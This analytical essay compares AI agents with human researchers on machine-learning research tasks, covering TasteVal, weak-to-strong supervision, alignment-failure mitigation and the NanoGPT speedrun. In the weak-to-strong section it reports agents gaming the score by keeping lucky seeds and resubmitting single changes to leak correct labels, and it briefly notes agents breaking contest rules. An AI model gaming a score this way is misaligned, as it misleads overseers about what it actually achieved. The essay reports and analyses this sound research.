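TasteVal measures human-equivalent effort directly only when people are ahead. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 has a compute multiplier of 0.07, so its full 40 GPU-hours got it about as far as the experts got in three. For GPT-5, the equivalent is about five expert GPU-hours. On any task where Opus 5.5 finished ahead, the equivalent is more than 40, but TasteVal can't measure how much more because the experts' budget ended at 40 GPU-hours.

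In the invented example, the expert reaches 0.88 after 20 GPU-hours, 0.95 after 30 and 1.00 after 40. The shape of that curve doesn't settle how long the expert would need to reach the leading model's final 1.14.

- If the expert keeps gaining 0.05 every ten hours, the answer is 68 GPU-hours.
- If each doubling of compute adds 0.12, as it did between 20 and 40 hours, the answer is about 90.
- If each ten-hour gain is 5/7 of the one before, as 0.05 is of 0.07, the expert levels off at 1.125 and never gets there.

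All three rules match the expert's gain between 30 and 40 GPU-hours, and the last two also match the score at 20 GPU-hours. The first two imply that the expert would have needed at most a few more weeks to match the model, while the third implies that this expert could not have matched it even with more time.

The headline figure of 2.30 already includes an assumption about this missing stretch. A direct comparison leaves out whatever a model does beyond the experts' final score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the best runs of Opus 5.0 and then convert the result into expert units. To find the conversion rate, they use models that they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. In another invented example, a new model is 1.2 times as efficient as Opus 5.0's best runs, and the conversion rate from those runs to the experts is 1.9. The new model's multiplier is then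 1.2 × 1.9, or about 2.3.

This method assumes that the conversion rate is the same at every score, including scores no expert reached. If people would have levelled off soon after 40 hours, the true multiplier at Opus 5.5's final score is much higher than 2.30, or infinite. If the experts were about to make a breakthrough, it is lower. This assumption affects the trend across models less than the multiplier itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts, the doubling time stayed close to three months.

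If the multiplier stayed constant at 2.3, the experts would reach Opus 5.5's final score after 92 GPU-hours. At the median expert's pace, that is about 154 hours of work, or just under four working weeks. This is a guess based on an average over very different tasks, but it is the kind of number people mean when they say a human team could have done it with more time.

Some evidence suggests that the ratio stays constant within the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every run had stopped early, and Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every cut-off from 10 to 40 GPU-hours. In RE-Bench, by contrast, the experts closed a fourfold gap in score between two hours and eight. The two results are only loosely comparable, because an AI agent did the coding for both sides in TasteVal, while slow coding may have held people back in RE-Bench's first two hours.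 Newer models also make better use of long budgets than older ones did. Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 GPU-hours in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5.

Jaffe and Sherburn see no clear evidence that a larger GPU budget would have let the experts outperform the models. But outperforming a model that also gets the larger budget is harder than matching the score it had after 40 hours, and human-equivalent time depends only on matching that score. People could therefore fall further behind the models even if the human-equivalent time for any particular result were short.

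### Three experts per task

The 24 human runs average three per task, and the human baseline uses the best of them. The full calculation makes this baseline even harder to beat, because at each score it uses whichever expert got there with the least compute. It can therefore combine one person's fast start with another's strong finish. TasteVal averages the runs for the models, so it compares a model's typical run with the best of about three people. A typical expert would have done worse against the same model.

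If experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, so hiring ten experts per task instead of three could have raised the best human score considerably. Their interval of 1.15 to 4.37 doesn't account for which experts they happened to hire, because they computed it by resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the experts' curves fixed. Since the lower end is only just above 1, I think Opus 5.5's lead over strong experts is likely but not established.

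The experts were also still learning to use the system. In an average run, the monitor rejected 5.6 of the 49 experiments they proposed, compared with 0.5 of 24 for Opus 5.5. The usual reason was that the description left too much out. Rejections per proposal fell by 69% between the first ten GPU-hours and the last ten. A rejected proposal used no GPU time, so it did little direct harm to the experts' scores, but rewriting it took attention, and the models rarely had to do this.

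Having an agent write all the code may have affected people and models differently. When Opus 4.8 did its own coding, its compute multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got when a separate agent did it. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't run this comparison with people. Some researchers get their ideas from reading logs and stepping through code, and they would have lost more than the model did by handing off the coding. Others would have been much slower without the agent.

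### How each side used its compute

The experts proposed about twice as many experiments as Opus 5.5 on the same compute, so the model's lead doesn't seem to come from having more chances to change course. People typically changed one thing per experiment. Fable 5.1, whose habits Jaffe and Sherburn describe in more detail, put several training runs into each experiment and rarely dropped an idea partway through.

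People were better at dealing with noise. Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. TasteVal's tasks deliberately use low-noise scoring, so skipping such checks does little harm. On a noisier problem, a model could use much of its budget building on improvements that weren't real, and the experts' habit of measuring noise would help more.

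Neither side produced anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model with web access sort 540 of the models' submissions into four classes: "tuned" (a known recipe with adjusted settings), "composed" (a new combination of known parts), "modified" (at least one known part structurally changed) and "invented" (at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature). None of the 540 counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. Of the experts' few submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% were composed and 8%, or about two, were modified.

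TasteVal therefore compares how well people and models choose, combine and adjust existing methods, which is probably a lot of everyday machine-learning research. But a person who needs a month to invent a new kind of method couldn't do it in 67 hours of work, and extra calendar time might help people most with invention.

The tasks also had an unusually clear measure of success. To see how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function from the models on four tasks. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The lower figures also compare the models with experts who still had the scoring function. Without it, the experts would have done worse too, perhaps by just as much.

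Scoring usually took less than ten minutes, and an average experiment used one or two GPU-hours. A training run that lasts a week allows far fewer corrections, and TasteVal has no direct evidence on whether people or agents handle that better. It also doesn't cover research in which dozens of experiments run at once, though Jaffe and Sherburn think models' efficiency is probably growing faster in that kind of work.

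### Equal compute, unequal money

An attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Most of the expert's cost was salary, at $119 an hour. Both sides spent the same $100 on experiments, for 40 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour.

If people and the model get equal budgets and experiment compute stays at 40 GPU-hours, the model's extra money has to go into inference compute, which lets it think for longer between experiments. Spending the money on 32 model attempts for each human one would use 1,280 GPU-hours of experiments, and the comparison would no longer show who makes better use of 40.

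Jaffe and Sherburn tried a modest version of this. While an experiment ran, they didn't let Opus 5.0 idle until it had produced 200,000 tokens of thinking and other output. The model searched the literature more widely, wrote down predictions before seeing results and set conditions for abandoning an experiment. On six tasks, runs cost 53% more and compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement. Even then, a run cost a small fraction of what an expert's attempt cost, so nobody has tested what a model could do with $9,000 of thinking and 40 GPU-hours.

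On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people and cost less. Within the budgets they observed, there was therefore no break-even amount, which METR calls the expenditure horizon.

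## What can be concluded when the two sides had different budgets?

TasteVal gave both sides 40 GPU-hours per task, but few comparisons match budgets so closely. An unmatched comparison can still answer the same-deadline question if every mismatch favours the losing side. A well-run team never does worse for having more compute or time, since it can leave the extra unused. So if people lose with at least as much compute (C' ≥ C) and at least as much time (T' ≥ T) as the agents, they would also have lost on equal terms:

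Y_A(C, T) > Y_H(C', T') ≥ Y_H(C, T).

The argument fails if the winners had more of something that mattered.

In three studies from 2026, the agents and the people had different budgets. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) compared nine agents with two people on one training problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) compared agents with 28 outside researchers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) tested agents on two research questions that people had already spent months on. The agents won the first two comparisons and lost the third. None of the three studies shows how long a human team would have needed to match the agents.

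| Study and side | Time | Experiment compute | Scored attempts | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: two people | 7 days | Not reported | Not reported | Tune four published methods |
| Same study: nine agents | 5 days (800 agent-hours) | Part of a total cost of about $18,000 | Unlimited | Tune or invent any method, starting with the people's code |
| Chen and colleagues: 28 people | Up to 8 hours per idea | None of their own | One per idea | Write a proposal |
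| Same study: five agents per problem | Up to 48 hours | About 30 minutes on one GPU per method | Roughly 150 | Propose, train, read the score, revise |
| *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*: the original researchers | Months | Far more GPU-hours than the agents | Not applicable | Write a full paper |
| Same study: one agent system per question | 6 days | GPU credits, plus $3,000 for running the model | One final grading | Answer one question from that paper |

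### Tuning old methods and inventing new ones

Wen and colleagues worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the teacher, labels training examples, and a larger model, the student, learns from those labels, mistakes included. On the main dataset, the models predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The score is "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

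PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.23 if it is right 64.6% of the time, and 0.97 if it is right 79.4% of the time. These accuracies are invented, but 0.23 was the people's best PGR and 0.97 was the agents'.

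The people were two of the study's authors, who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked for five days.

If the two people worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' 800. But the agents' hours include waiting for training runs, while the people's hours exclude nights, when runs could continue. Fine-tuning runs took less than two hours each. At two hours a run, a person could read about five results a day, including one from overnight, or 35 in the week. An agent could read about 44 in its 89 hours. One person and one agent would therefore get through a similar number of rounds of experiments, and the agents' advantage was that there were nine of them, presumably with more GPUs. The gap in cost looks smaller. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid their experts,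 112 hours would cost $16,800 before any GPU time.

The two sides had different tasks, and this matters more than their different hours. The people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the people's code for the old ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the agents' work as five "further" days and plots their progress from the human result at hour zero. The human score of 0.23 is therefore closer to the agents' starting point than to a competing final score. People who started from that score and were allowed to invent methods might also have gone well past it.

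People could probably have found some of the agents' methods with more time. One that scored 0.68 first trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. This slightly extends one of the four methods the people had tuned, and a researcher could plausibly have thought of it in another week. A method that scored 0.93 is far more elaborate. It searches for a pattern of activity inside the student that separates true from false, uses that pattern to decide which labels to trust, and then improves the student through small random changes.

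Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail. People following their own judgement might have tried those directions late or never. This is weak evidence that the agents had an advantage in the range of ideas they tried, because researchers with months to work also eventually try ideas they doubt.

People also contributed to the 0.97 by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internals. Nine agents that started without directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, those agents still reached almost triple the human baseline, or a PGR a little under 0.69. If one run of each kind is a fair guide, the directions added at least 0.28. A human team should get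 the same directions in any rerun.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some gamed the score. They trained with many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. They also changed one answer at a time and resubmitted, so the change in score revealed the correct label. On a maths dataset, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

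Wen and colleagues defend unlimited submissions on the grounds that only a very strict cap, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed the agents' gaming of the score. Under any practical cap, the agents spread out their submissions and still gamed it. This finding is a good reason to check the winning methods on new data, but it doesn't make the comparison fair, because frequent scoring also helps honest researchers and the people's score of 0.23 may have come from far fewer scored attempts.

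The checks on new data suggest the gain was real but partly specific to the dataset. With retuned settings, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had earlier scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude, and they tested only one method. Still, a human team would only have to match 0.97 on one dataset, which is a much smaller achievement than a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision.

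Wen and colleagues conclude that it is already practical to automate research on problems with an automatic score. The $18,000 cost supports that conclusion regardless of what people could have done with more time. Anthropic adds that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the result doesn't mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists. It also suggests that agents could use sheer volume to "brute force" findings that a researcher with excellent taste might have made. If that is how the agents outperformed people, their advantage was in speed or cost, and people could have reached the same result.

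The study answers the same-deadline question only for people restricted to four old methods, and only if they had at least as much compute as the agents. In a proper human-only arm, people would get the agents' starting code, directions, GPU allowance and access to scores, and would be free to invent new methods. Recording their PGR after five days, then letting them continue until it reached 0.97 or levelled off, would address all three questions. A cheaper test, without people, would restrict the agents to tuning the same four methods. If the agents also finished near 0.23, the freedom to invent would explain most of the gap.

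### Proposals without experiments

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the 28 researchers could invent methods but couldn't run experiments. The study covers ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves badly, such as deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to get around its safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. The copies read earlier work, proposed a method, trained the model, saw the score and tried again.

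Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. For each idea, they had up to eight hours to fill in a web form describing the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model on it three times with different random seeds.

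Each training run took 30 minutes, so the agents' roughly 150 methods used about 75 GPU-hours per failure, compared with about 1.5 for each human idea. The agents could also learn from every score, while the researchers could not respond to theirs.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9). Five agents working for 6.4 hours comes to 32 agent-hours. The researchers spent at most 34 hours per failure on average, so the two sides had done about the same amount of work by then, but the researchers lacked feedback.

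The scoring rule made that lack especially damaging. Each failure has three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closes on each benchmark, then combine these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. An idea that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks but made a third slightly worse would therefore score zero, as would one that failed a check on the model's general abilities. An agent could see which benchmark score hadn't improved and fix the problem in its next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to pull ahead.

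Untested human ideas sometimes came close to the agents' results. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared a core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Anthropic reports that the agents' version did 20% better. The person who proposed the human version described its settings as starting values to tune, but never got to tune them. On jailbreaks, the agents needed 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven human ideas. At a steady pace, they would have scored at least 45 methods by then.

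Anthropic's summary also compares the agents' 85% on deception with 20% for the human researchers. This makes the gap look far wider because the 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas, and these ended with scores similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The result also suggests that the starting idea matters less than the testing that follows. If so, people in the study were left out of the most valuable part of the process. The evidence is indirect, because agents did the testing in both kinds of run and could use the same survey of earlier work.

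Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as "a direct comparison", because the researchers couldn't iterate. They also note that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the agents' figure upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, noise alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. They accept, too, that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time, resources and incentive. They argue that the result still supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. For all ten failures, the agents' best methods also improved on the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw, so noise alone does not explain their scores.

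The study shows that a search with feedback beats a proposal without it, but it leaves all three questions open for a team that can run experiments. More time on the web form wouldn't have helped much, because the researchers would still have had no results to learn from. In a useful human-only arm, researchers would have the same 75 GPU-hours per failure, the same scoring system and about 150 scored attempts, with a coding agent to implement their ideas, as in TasteVal. Reading the scores at ten minutes per result would take 25 hours, so one person could do it within a few weeks. If researchers kept going until they passed the agents' best score, the time they took would be the human-equivalent time.

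In another part of the study, the human side had the larger budget. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The agent directly targeted the ten failures in the audit, while production training also has to cover behaviour that the audit doesn't measure. We therefore can't conclude from the close scores that the agent did most of the production team's work in 60 hours.

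### Budgets that agents leave unspent

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lost to people who had far more time, but the agents stopped with most of their money unspent. The result is therefore better evidence of how the two sides would compare on equal budgets than if the agents had been cut off when they might still have caught up.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question and couldn't look up the answers, because the papers weren't public. It could check its remaining time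 and money at any moment and was told to use what was left. Researchers from the original teams then graded the results like conference submissions. They gave its paper on personality traits 2 out of 6 and its paper on the alarm 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The first agent used just over a third of its $3,000 model budget, and the second used about 40%. The first planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it settled on one after five hours because early results looked good. The second tried and rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then spent the remaining days writing up a negative result, although its AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts.

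Kirgis and colleagues argue that with more time, the agents would have written longer papers with the same central limitations. They point out that the original researchers helped set the budgets, that the agents had only one question from each paper to answer, and that the graders objected to which data and experiments the agents chose, not how many. They also ran a small test in which the agents got another 24 hours after submitting their papers at the original five-day deadline. The first agent used the time to run a nine-hour test of a new method on three GPUs, which failed. Neither paper improved enough to satisfy the AI reviewer. One extra day can't rule out a breakthrough given a month, but the agents had stopped looking for new approaches, so a breakthrough was unlikely.

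Kirgis and colleagues reran the alarm question with a second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using software that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent behaved differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses and had little left when it began testing its chosen solution at a larger scale. Its paper had many of the same weaknesses, but here a larger budget might have helped.

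Early stopping also affects tasks with automatic scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train small language models, saying that people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. In the weak-to-strong study, nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours. The total would have been 1,080 if they had all worked for five full days, so some of them probably finished early too. If an agent stops at 40% of its budget, doubling the budget may not change its result, so a comparison should report how much each side used as well as how much it was allowed.

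The low grades probably reflect how open-ended the work was more than a general weakness in the model, since Opus 4.8 came close to the best experts on TasteVal's scored tasks. But there were only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Some members of the core team had publicly doubted that AI systems would soon improve themselves without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. In the other two studies, Anthropic was testing its own models.

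For these two questions, people could almost certainly do better than the agents with enough time, because the original researchers had already produced work that they judged to be better. The study doesn't show whether people would do better by the same deadline, because nobody knows what those researchers had after six days, and it might not have been publishable either. Testing this would require giving researchers who are new to the questions six days and the same GPU credits, then having the original teams grade their papers and the agents' papers blind. If the newcomers also got 1s and 2s, the deadline would explain much of the agents' failure. Grading the newcomers' drafts each day would also give the human-equivalent time for the agents' papers.

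## Can a public record set by people stand in for a human team?

Hiring researchers to repeat an agent's project is slow and expensive. A public contest could provide a cheaper comparison, because people have already worked on the same problem and anyone can check their scores. But a record is only the best score submitted so far, and it doesn't come with the compute C and calendar time T that we would need to treat it as Y_H(C, T). Several groups have still used one contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare agents with people.

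### The contest and its tracks

In the speedrun, which Keller Jordan created, contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters until its validation loss falls to 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't trained on.

On the time track, contestants compete to reach the target fastest on eight H100 GPUs. The rules from late 2024, which BlinkDL's *RWKV-7* copied along with the contest's code, barred contestants from changing the data but allowed almost anything else. People redesigned the model, wrote faster GPU code and updated their software. Installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, cut one record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes. Overall, the record time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 77.34 seconds by June 2026. Wang (2026) credits the last improvement, from 79.7 seconds, to an AI system built by the company Recursive.

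On the step track, the contestant who needs the fewest training steps wins, however long training takes. A step is one update of the model's parameters. Contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the learning rate and the parameters' starting values. The optimizer is the rule for turning the model's errors into parameter updates. Most entries build on Muon, an optimizer that came out of the time track and that developers have since used to train much larger models.

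Even the starting point on this track depends on how hard people have tried to improve it. In a post collected on Backlist, a contributor reports cutting Muon's step count from 3,325 to 3,250 just by choosing better settings, and warns that a weak baseline can make any idea look promising.

### Two weeks on idle GPUs

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) covers two weeks of agent runs on the step track. The company let two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), use its idle GPUs. They did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia GPU than the H100. Claude Code's best recipe needed 2,930 steps and Codex's needed 2,950, while the human record stood at 2,990. Claude Code's 60-step improvement (2%) is smaller than the 75 steps that the contributor on Backlist gained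 by tuning.

The agents relied heavily on human entries. They could read the contest's pull requests, which are proposed changes to its public code, and their final recipes combined several versions of Muon that people had posted there. Claude Code found one of these, Contra-Muon, only because it had stopped working and fetched the latest entries when staff restarted it. Neither agent reliably looked for new entries during a run.

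Staff intervened about 100 times. Usually they were just checking what an agent was doing, but they also stepped in when one broke the rules or spent too long on a single method. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions, and in the first session it sat idle for about 22 hours. Staff also made an important correction early on, when the agents were treating 3,500 steps as the score to beat and had to be told to keep improving on each new record.

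Prime Intellect also thanks Jordan for an early reminder to prune, or remove parts of a recipe that no longer help. A thorough round of pruning and retuning cut Claude Code's best result by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

In one session, the agents had to put every idea through a novelty check before testing it. Nothing they tried improved on the baseline.

Meanwhile, people kept submitting entries. The session after the novelty test left the agents at 3,040 and 3,037 steps, and the human record then fell below both. Prime Intellect started a final session to see how far the agents could get overnight. That session began with people's newest ideas and the agents' own earlier work, and it produced the 2,930-step result. People starting from the same material would therefore probably need much less effort to cut the last 60 steps than one might infer from the 10,000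 runs.

### Agents without the internet

Prime Intellect suspected that access to existing entries had discouraged the agents from thinking of new ideas. In its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, agents had no internet access. The company did 153 autonomous runs with 18 models, giving each run eight H200s. The agents started from a tuned version of Muon that needed 3,290 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries.

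Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days. Prime Intellect compares this with a human record of 2,600, so Fable 5 closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%

of the gap. It made about half of that progress on the first day, when it got to 3,010. Opus 5 came second, with 2,920 steps after 2.9 days.

Both ends of this scale are uncertain. The contest had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. If the 2,600-step entry also needed 40 more steps to pass, Fable 5 closed 87% of the gap. That entry was also still an open pull request. Prime Intellect calls it the human record but doesn't say who made it or whether they used AI.

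Luck also affects the results. Two runs of the same model with the same software were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is nearly the size of the agents' winning margin in May. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one, so Fable 5's 2,726 is a best result, not a typical one. The human record is also the best of an unknown number of attempts.

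Both studies ran GPT-5.5 in Codex with the same reasoning setting. It got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human entries and build on Claude Code's work, but only to 3,234 in August, when it could do neither. The August run lasted 1.1 days and had to meet a stricter test, so lack of access doesn't explain the whole difference. But in the first May session, before Codex saw Claude Code's notes, its best result was 3,296. Much of its later improvement probably came from people's ideas and from Claude Code.

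Neither study shows whether agents or people would do better with the same deadline, because the winners had an advantage in both. The agents won in May, but they could build on everything people had published. They lost in August to people who had months to work, the internet and each other's entries.

The same problem affects NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark by the company Intology. According to Prime Intellect, the agents tested had about 2.7 days on eight H100s without internet access, and recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. The community happened to take five months, but a full-time team might have needed much less time or might never have found some of the ideas.

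### How many runs would people need?

Suppose a person takes ten minutes to read a result and choose what to do next. Doing this for all 10,000 runs from May would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 working weeks. Five people could finish in just over eight weeks. Finishing in the agents' two weeks would take 21 people who did nothing else.

Reading would limit a small team more than hardware would. An average run used 1.4 H200-hours, so a machine with eight H200s would finish one in about ten and a half minutes. One person could just about keep up with one such machine during working hours, but the agents kept the equivalent of five machines running day and night.

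A sensible team wouldn't read every run separately, though, because many runs repeat a recipe with a different random seed, and a person can read the average. If the 10,000 runs came in groups of eight, the reading time would fall to 208 hours, or about five weeks for one person. A team could also skip some of the work the agents did. Codex sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings, or ended runs before the learning rate had finished falling. When testing a new optimizer, the agents didn't always retune the learning rate first, so they may have rejected good ideas and then used more runs looking for replacements.

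Other searches needed far fewer experiments. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the results table for the August study, appears to list 811 experiments for Fable 5 and 292 for Opus 5. ScaleAutoResearch, another automated project that entered the speedrun, used about 300 experiments and 5,000 hours on A40s, which are older and much slower GPUs.

| Search | Runs or experiments | Experiment compute | Reading time at ten minutes each |
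|---|---|---|---|
| Codex and Claude Code, May | about 10,000 | 14,000 H200-hours | 1,667 hours |
| Fable 5, August | 811 | up to 1,670 H200-hours | 135 hours |
| Opus 5, August | 292 | up to 560 H200-hours | 49 hours |
| ScaleAutoResearch | about 300 | 5,000 A40-hours | 50 hours |

The counts aren't fully comparable, because one experiment in August could include several training runs. But at May's average compute per run, Fable 5's compute would have been enough for only about 1,200 runs.

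If one H200 does the work of six A40s, ScaleAutoResearch used the equivalent of about 830 H200-hours, or 6% of the compute the agents used in May. That is roughly a 17-fold difference, so we shouldn't conclude that ScaleAutoResearch was 33 times as efficient. It also started from a different record. A search that starts from a later record builds on all the useful experiments behind it, although the easiest gains may already be gone. Projects that run 300 experiments and find nothing rarely publish an entry, so the searches we hear about are likely to be the lucky ones.

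The gap suggests that 10,000 runs were far more than the problem required. The May agents used GPUs that would otherwise have sat idle, so there was little reason to be selective. The best evidence is that Opus 5 beat the May result by ten steps with 292 experiments and no access to human entries. Opus 5 is a newer model, so some of the reduction in experiments comes from better choices.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents can get with at most 100 experiments. It used Karpathy's small language-model project and set nine goals, such as fewer parameters, less memory or fewer training steps. The simplest method kept one version of the program, tried one change at a time and adopted any improvement. With Opus 5, this method cut the number of training steps from 761 to 295. It ranked second overall with both models tested, ahead of several more elaborate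 systems, including one that kept up to four versions at once.

A person could follow that simple method and read 100 results in about 17 hours. But large gains were easier to find than on the speedrun's step track, because the starting program hadn't been through two years of competition and agents could change the whole model as well as the optimizer.

The August study also shows how careful measurement reduces the number of experiments needed. Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the random variation between training runs. In 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and in 42 it also found that the loss changes slightly even when the recipe and seed stay the same. This second source of noise is much smaller, so comparing two recipes on the same seed reveals differences that would otherwise take many more training runs to detect. An experienced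 researcher could use the same method.

If people chose experiments as well as the better August agents, they might need 300 to 1,000 experiments to get a result like the one in May. That means 50 to 170 hours of reading, or one to four weeks for one person. This estimate leaves out writing code and looking for ideas, and a team might choose worse experiments than Opus 5 did. Still, 42 weeks is probably much too high for the reading a good team would need to do.

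### Where the human records came from

A record would be a better substitute for a human team if we knew what kind of work produced it. In April 2026, METR published a classification of the 77 records that 36 contributors had set on the time track since May 2024. It used Claude Code to help rate the depth of each idea. Shallow ideas include tuning a setting or updating a library, moderate ones need expertise, deep ones are novel or make an unexpected connection between fields, and breakthroughs are new research that others widely adopt, such as Muon. METR also recorded whether contributors imported each idea from elsewhere, adapted it or invented it for the speedrun.

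Together, the 77 records made training 31 times as fast. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6, which multiply to 31 apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, where successive speedups add up, invented ideas account for only about 14% of the progress. Shallow and moderate ideas together contributed a factor of about 21.

Most of the human progress therefore came from finding, adjusting and combining known methods, as the agents did in both of Prime Intellect's studies. This makes it more plausible that people could match the agents' results with more time, since the work mainly takes patience and wide reading.

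Invention became more common as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the rest. That is about 19 inventions in 14 months, or one every three weeks from the entire community. If the step track is similar, the community would often go several days without inventing anything that worked. The failed novelty session in May is therefore weak evidence that agents are worse than people at inventing. The August study is stronger evidence, because none of its 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, but Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the cause is the models or the speedrun itself.

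Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none as invented, but it thinks they look much like other recent entries. One of the agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR doesn't know how much people guided these agents or how many attempts failed.

The other 73 records may also have involved AI. The official history shows when an agent gets credit, but a contributor who asked a chatbot for ideas, or had a coding assistant write the GPU code, would still appear as a human. The public record therefore doesn't qualify as a human-only arm.

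### Hidden effort and shared ideas

A public record also omits most of the effort people put in. The contest's history doesn't include hours worked or total GPU use, though METR later estimated contributors' hours from interviews. It lists only the attempts that succeeded, a problem METR calls survivorship bias. Prime Intellect published logs of about 10,000 runs. People would have used about as many if each of their 77 records took 130 unreported runs, but the real number could be much higher or lower.

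The contributors weren't a team in the usual sense, since each could start from the latest record and spend as much time as they liked. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes to the time track from 2025, each estimated to have saved roughly half a second to four seconds. One team might have found several of these, but perhaps not all 16. But a full-time team with plenty of GPUs might have progressed faster than people working in their spare time. The record could therefore overestimate or underestimate what a particular team would have achieved.

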